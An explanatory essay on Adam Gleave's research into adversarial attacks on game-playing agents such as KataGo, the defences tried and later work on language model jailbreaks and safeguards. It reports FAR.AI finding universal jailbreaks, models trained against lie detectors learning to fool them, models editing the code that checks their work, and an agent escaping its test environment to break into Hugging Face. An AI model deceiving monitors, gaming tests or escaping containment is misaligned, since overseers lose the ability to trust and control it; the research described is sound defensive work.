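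David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play. This fits Gleave's explanation, because the same network plays both colours in self-play. If it misjudges these groups, neither side is likely to exploit the mistake or learn to avoid it. Although people had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

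The second adversary won most of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | original | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 84%. A search of 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so few people could use more search as a defence.

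### How much search helped

Gleave's prediction about networks without search was clearly correct. Without search, KataGo's network was about as good as a professional, but it lost every game to the second adversary.

He was also right that search would make the attack harder. The second adversary consistently beat the patched network after about 220 million training steps when the network played without search, but it struggled until nearly 500 million steps when the network searched with 4,096 visits. The later steps also took more computation, since KataGo had to search during the training games. In total, training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and roughly 100 times as much as the pass trick. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

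But search did not protect KataGo, because the adversary learned to set traps that KataGo had to look further ahead to see. Wang and colleagues looked at ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an early version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games that KataGo, with a million visits, had lost to the final adversary. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

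Part of the reason is probably that the search depends on the network. If the network misjudges the ring and the capture lies beyond the moves that the search examines, the program can't detect the danger. Filan's opening mistakes have a similar cause, although KataGo looks much further ahead than he does.

Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, shared KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

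People did much better with the method. Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later used the same method against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

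### Does skilled play become transitive?

The adversaries were still bad at Go. A novice coauthor beat both of them, and the second played more than 2,300 public games on KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. The masked runner revealed the same kind of cycle in the robot game, but this one includes one of the best Go players in the world.

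Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players get better. Wang and colleagues present their cycle as evidence against this, because if it were true, KataGo's results should be mostly transitive. However, the cycle includes a very weak player, so it does not show that cycles are common among strong ones. Wang and colleagues also assume some transitivity when they estimate KataGo's strength, because they combine ratings of programs and people who mostly never played each other. This makes sense only if results among strong players roughly follow a ranking.

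The KataGo result shows that a player who beats everyone near the top can still lose to a weaker player. Gleave's resigning player had already shown that this was possible in principle, and KataGo is a real example that came from ordinary training. A high rating is good evidence of how a program will do against opponents like those it has already played, but not against one trained specifically to beat it.

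## What such failures mean for AI safety

Gleave argues that these failures matter for AI safety, although nobody is harmed when a simulated runner falls over or a Go program loses a game. He makes four claims at different points in the interview to support this. He says that ordinary testing misses such faults, that searching for them helps but cannot replace better training, that publicising them leads people to fix them, and that what researchers learn from present systems will apply to more advanced ones.

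### Why ordinary testing is not enough

Gleave tells Filan that he began the project partly out of frustration with how reinforcement learning researchers test their systems. Most papers in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines such as aircraft, prove that a controller will work under stated conditions, whereas reinforcement learning researchers train a policy and then check whether it seems to work. Gleave thinks giving up the proofs was often worthwhile, because reinforcement learning has made progress on problems that were hard to solve with control theory. But as reinforcement learning gets closer to real applications, he wants to regain some of that assurance, through stricter engineering and testing if theory can't provide it.

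Gleave doesn't blame the OpenAI team, who in his view evaluated their robots well by the standards of the field. Engineers test for the failures they can imagine, and it is hard to imagine a runner collapsing because a blocker lies down. He would like evaluations to include something like *fuzz testing*, in which software engineers feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what makes it crash. His results suggest random inputs would not be enough, since a tester who used only random opponents would have approved the runner.

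Gleave says such a fault matters beyond security because an ordinary opponent could trigger it by chance, and because its existence shows how little people understand a policy that looked reasonable in every test. He attributes the misconception that it is a matter for security specialists to the word "adversarial" in the paper's title, which suggests that only an attacker would trigger it.

The first of these points depends on how widely people use the system. If a program plays ten million games a year, a failure that happens once in a million games will happen about ten times a year. But accidents can also be extremely rare. People had used KataGo for years before anyone was known to have exploited its trouble with rings. Gleave's point about understanding applies better to KataGo, which often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% just before it lost. Its users were wrong to trust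 that estimate, whether or not anyone was attacking.

Filan suggests that nobody had done this work earlier because most reinforcement learning benchmarks, such as Atari games, have only one player. Gleave expects most real systems to operate among other agents, although he says a self-driving car might do reasonably well by treating other cars as obstacles.

### What a search cannot show

A failed attack doesn't prove that the victim is sound because, as Gleave says, researchers can never be sure they have tried every attack. A mathematical proof that the network is sound would settle the question, but is very hard to obtain, especially when nobody can describe the network's environment exactly. He would therefore also like better *interpretability* methods, which researchers use to work out what a network is computing from its internal numbers. These methods might expose a fault before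 anyone finds an input that triggers it.

Gleave regards adversarial testing and interpretability as ways of deciding whether to trust a finished system. Developers can apply them to a system trained by any method and decline to deploy it if it fails. He expects commercial demand for them too, since regulators will probably oversee safety-critical uses and a public failure would embarrass the company. But he says testing "is only going to buy you time" if the training method itself tends to produce bad systems.

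Suppose a test passes every sound system and catches 95% of faulty ones. If a training method produces 100 sound systems in every 1,000, all 100 will pass, and so will 45 of the 900 faulty ones, so 31% of the systems that pass are faulty. If it produces only one sound system in 1,000, about 50 of the 51 that pass are faulty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a system is sound when the training method rarely produces sound systems.

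Gleave developed this argument in a 2023 essay for FAR.AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. A company that has spent a fortune on a system will probably adjust the training and try again after a failed check rather than abandon the system, which gives a faulty system more chances to pass. The check may also be a machine learning model with weaknesses of its own. The essay subjectively rates the risk of exploitation as high when developers train a system to satisfy such a model, for example one that stands in for human judges, and as low to medium for tools they use only to inspect a system.

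FAR.AI has since tried one version of this experiment. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Gleave describes training language models against lie detectors, other models meant to recognise deception. The language models became much more honest under some training set-ups but learned to fool the detector under others, which left the developer worse off than before. Gleave recommends keeping a second, more rigorous evaluation that isn't used in training.

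### Repairing KataGo

Gleave can't solve every problem himself, but he also hopes that a striking failure might attract researchers who would otherwise be trying to raise scores on existing benchmarks. He says the original work on adversarial examples had a similar effect. He admits that the videos of collapsing robots helped draw attention to his work, and that other papers of his, which he considers equally important technically, got far less.

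The attack on KataGo led to a quick response. From December 2022, KataGo's main training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from handwritten positions based on the ring attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other versions of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including Gleave, tested this defence and two of their own, using the same method of attack as before.

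The retrained KataGo never lost to the original ring adversary. New or further-trained adversaries did much better:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
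| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently planning to capture one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids. The gift adversary needed only 6% as much computation as its victim. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training. Tseng and colleagues then beat the May 2024 version with a bigger, oblong ring.

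For their own first defence, they trained the original KataGo against the original ring adversary until KataGo stopped improving. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and it could still beat the earlier adversaries.

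Even so, the ninth adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, after using 26% as much computation. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% as much computation as the final KataGo and won 81% of games at 512 visits. All these adversaries built rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who can defend against one of them can defend against the others about as easily, but KataGo's training on some rings did not prepare it well for the rest.

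The other defence replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer by self-play until it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A ring adversary that had trained further against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against such a network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

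This makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause of the weakness. The researchers now suspect self-play, as Gleave did in the interview, although they can't rule out a problem with deep learning in general. A much deeper transformer might do better.

The defences did help. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and new attacks became harder to find. Some of them also failed against deep search. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits instead of 512, whereas the original KataGo had lost nearly every game to the original adversary even with that much search. The gift attack also became weaker with more search.

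Gleave was right that publicity would bring repairs, but the repairs protected much better against known attacks than against close variations on them. Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that would not lose through blunders a person would avoid, and none of the three defences achieved this. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

At the time of the interview, Gleave was working on another defence, a victim that adapts after a loss so that the same trick works only once. However, reinforcement learning is slow, so a policy could lose many games before learning anything from them. The paper he hoped to finish does not appear in FAR.AI's list of his publications, which goes back to 2022. Tseng and colleagues still list defences that update during play as a possibility for future work.

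### Will future systems have the same faults?

Filan also suggests that if advanced AI is far off and nobody knows how people will build it, its faults may be quite different from those of present systems. Gleave accepts that this is a reason to do more general theoretical work, which he thinks others are better placed to do. But he expects some of the lessons to last. PPO may be out of fashion in ten years, he says, but researchers finishing their doctorates now will remember that capable systems can fail in surprising ways.

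Gleave also thinks the fault has little to do with neural networks themselves and can arise whenever a flexible learning system trains by self-play and encounters only a small fraction of possible situations. Without a great deal of computation, he says, the best achievable result may be a policy that detects unfamiliar situations and signals uncertainty about how to act. Filan makes the more general claim that training will always miss some part of an environment with enough dimensions. Gleave thinks this is likely but not certain. Some researchers have tried to show that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but how far their results apply depends on the shape of the set of natural inputs, which is hard to describe.

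Gleave says that some people whose opinions he respects hold an opposing view. They expect adversarial examples to disappear once classifiers recognise natural images as accurately as people do, since people seem to have little trouble with them. Filan asks whether classifiers have already reached that level. Gleave replies that they have on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but not on new photos taken with a phone. A classifier may score well on ImageNet by relying on accidental features of the collection, which an attacker can manipulate. He adds that evolution may have given people something like adversarial training, because their prey used camouflage.

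*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that KataGo is evidence against this hope. KataGo was far better than people at Go but still made mistakes that an amateur would avoid. A defender could reply that KataGo was never at human level on ring-shaped groups, and that a more general system would be. But if "human level" has to hold in every situation an attacker can produce, the prediction is nearly the same as the claim that a system without weaknesses can't be attacked.

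### Larger language models

Language models are a better test because they are much more general than KataGo. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters. It mostly used simple classification tasks and measured how often an attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Without adversarial training, making models larger did not reliably protect them. When the models judged film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when they classified spam, a model over 50 times larger than another was easier to fool, and size made no clear difference in a task about word lengths.

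Adversarial training helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models learned from fewer examples, although they needed more computation to reach the same robustness. They also better resisted attacks slightly different from those they had trained on. No model reliably resisted a very different attack, which resembles what happened with KataGo.

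Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders benefit more when both use more computation. Let D be the computation a defender uses for adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, A grew roughly as Dˢ, with s below 1. If s were ½, for example, quadrupling D would only double A. This relationship favoured attackers at every model size in the study. But attacking larger models took more computation for the same D, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

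The leading language models are far larger than these, and their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets around such safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works for most questions in a given area of harm. In *AI in 2025* (2025), based on a talk that December, Gleave reported that FAR.AI had found universal jailbreaks for both Claude 4.5 Opus and o3 within a week or two of testing. He thought the basic approach to safeguards worked but developers had implemented it sloppily.

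In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of the roughly 1,500 attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to the notes to another interview with Gleave, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. All four models were highly capable, so general ability can't explain the difference. Grok and Gemini were much more robust on biological topics than on chemical or nuclear ones, partly because developers had begun with biology. Robustness seems to have come from deliberate work on particular dangers, which fits the earlier finding that size alone doesn't reliably make models robust.

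The test was only a minimum standard. It left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal, and the adversaries in the robot games and Go succeeded by this kind of trial and error. Gleave says a determined expert can still break the best safeguards in weeks. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break the safeguards on models whose weights anyone can download.

Even so, these results changed his mind. He has worked in the field for a decade and for most of that time thought the problem unsolvable. He now believes that defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long exchange. An attacker fooling an image classifier needs only one wrong answer, but an attacker seeking this kind of help needs the model to interpret the harmful request correctly and keep complying for thousands of words without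 triggering any of the separate monitoring systems.

Several safeguards together can be much stronger than each one alone. If an attack has a 1% chance of getting past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, the chance is still 1%. Gleave warned in a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution that real layers often fail together, because developers build them from the same model or a few similar ones. He was optimistic in 2026, but made an exception for requests with both harmless and harmful uses, which are common in computer security.

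### How far away is advanced AI?

Filan asks how safety researchers should divide their time between fixing faults in existing systems and designing a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Gleave considers the two complementary and would put more effort into whichever is more neglected. But as of 2020 he thinks AGI is "quite a way away", and he worries that people designing for a system that doesn't exist can't tell whether their work is useful. He prefers to work on present problems that will probably still matter later, because other researchers and companies can show whether a solution works. He wouldn't want everyone to work this way.

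By 2023 Gleave had come to doubt that adversarial robustness would be solved in time. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve it before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The essay favours work on alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components, since many researchers had already worked on robustness and made only modest progress.

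In 2020, Gleave gave no date for AGI, so it is hard to say how far his expectations have moved since. In a September 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he distinguished three stages. The first, powerful tools, already existed in some fields. The second was agents that could carry out a whole cyberattack as well as the best human experts. His median estimate for these was five to seven years, though he didn't rule out two or three. The third was AI that could run a medium-sized company, for which his median estimate was about 14 years. That December, in *AI in 2025*, he found it plausible both that human-level AI was near and that the benchmarks behind this view were misleading.

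His estimate for agents soon looked too long. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave describes this as a familiar fault with wider effects. Researchers had known for years that models sometimes cheat on their tests, for instance by editing the code that checks their work. This agent instead found an unknown flaw in widely used software. The case supports his argument that faults in weaker systems can persist in stronger ones, though this fault differed from the one in his paper.

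Gleave now puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10% over the next few decades. He thinks developers could reduce it to around 1% without a research breakthrough, by engineering systems carefully and evaluating them properly before deployment. He is less confident that competing companies will cooperate. At a recent FAR.AI workshop, even a proposal that developers notify each other before training models that don't reason in readable language met resistance, because people feared it would leak trade secrets.
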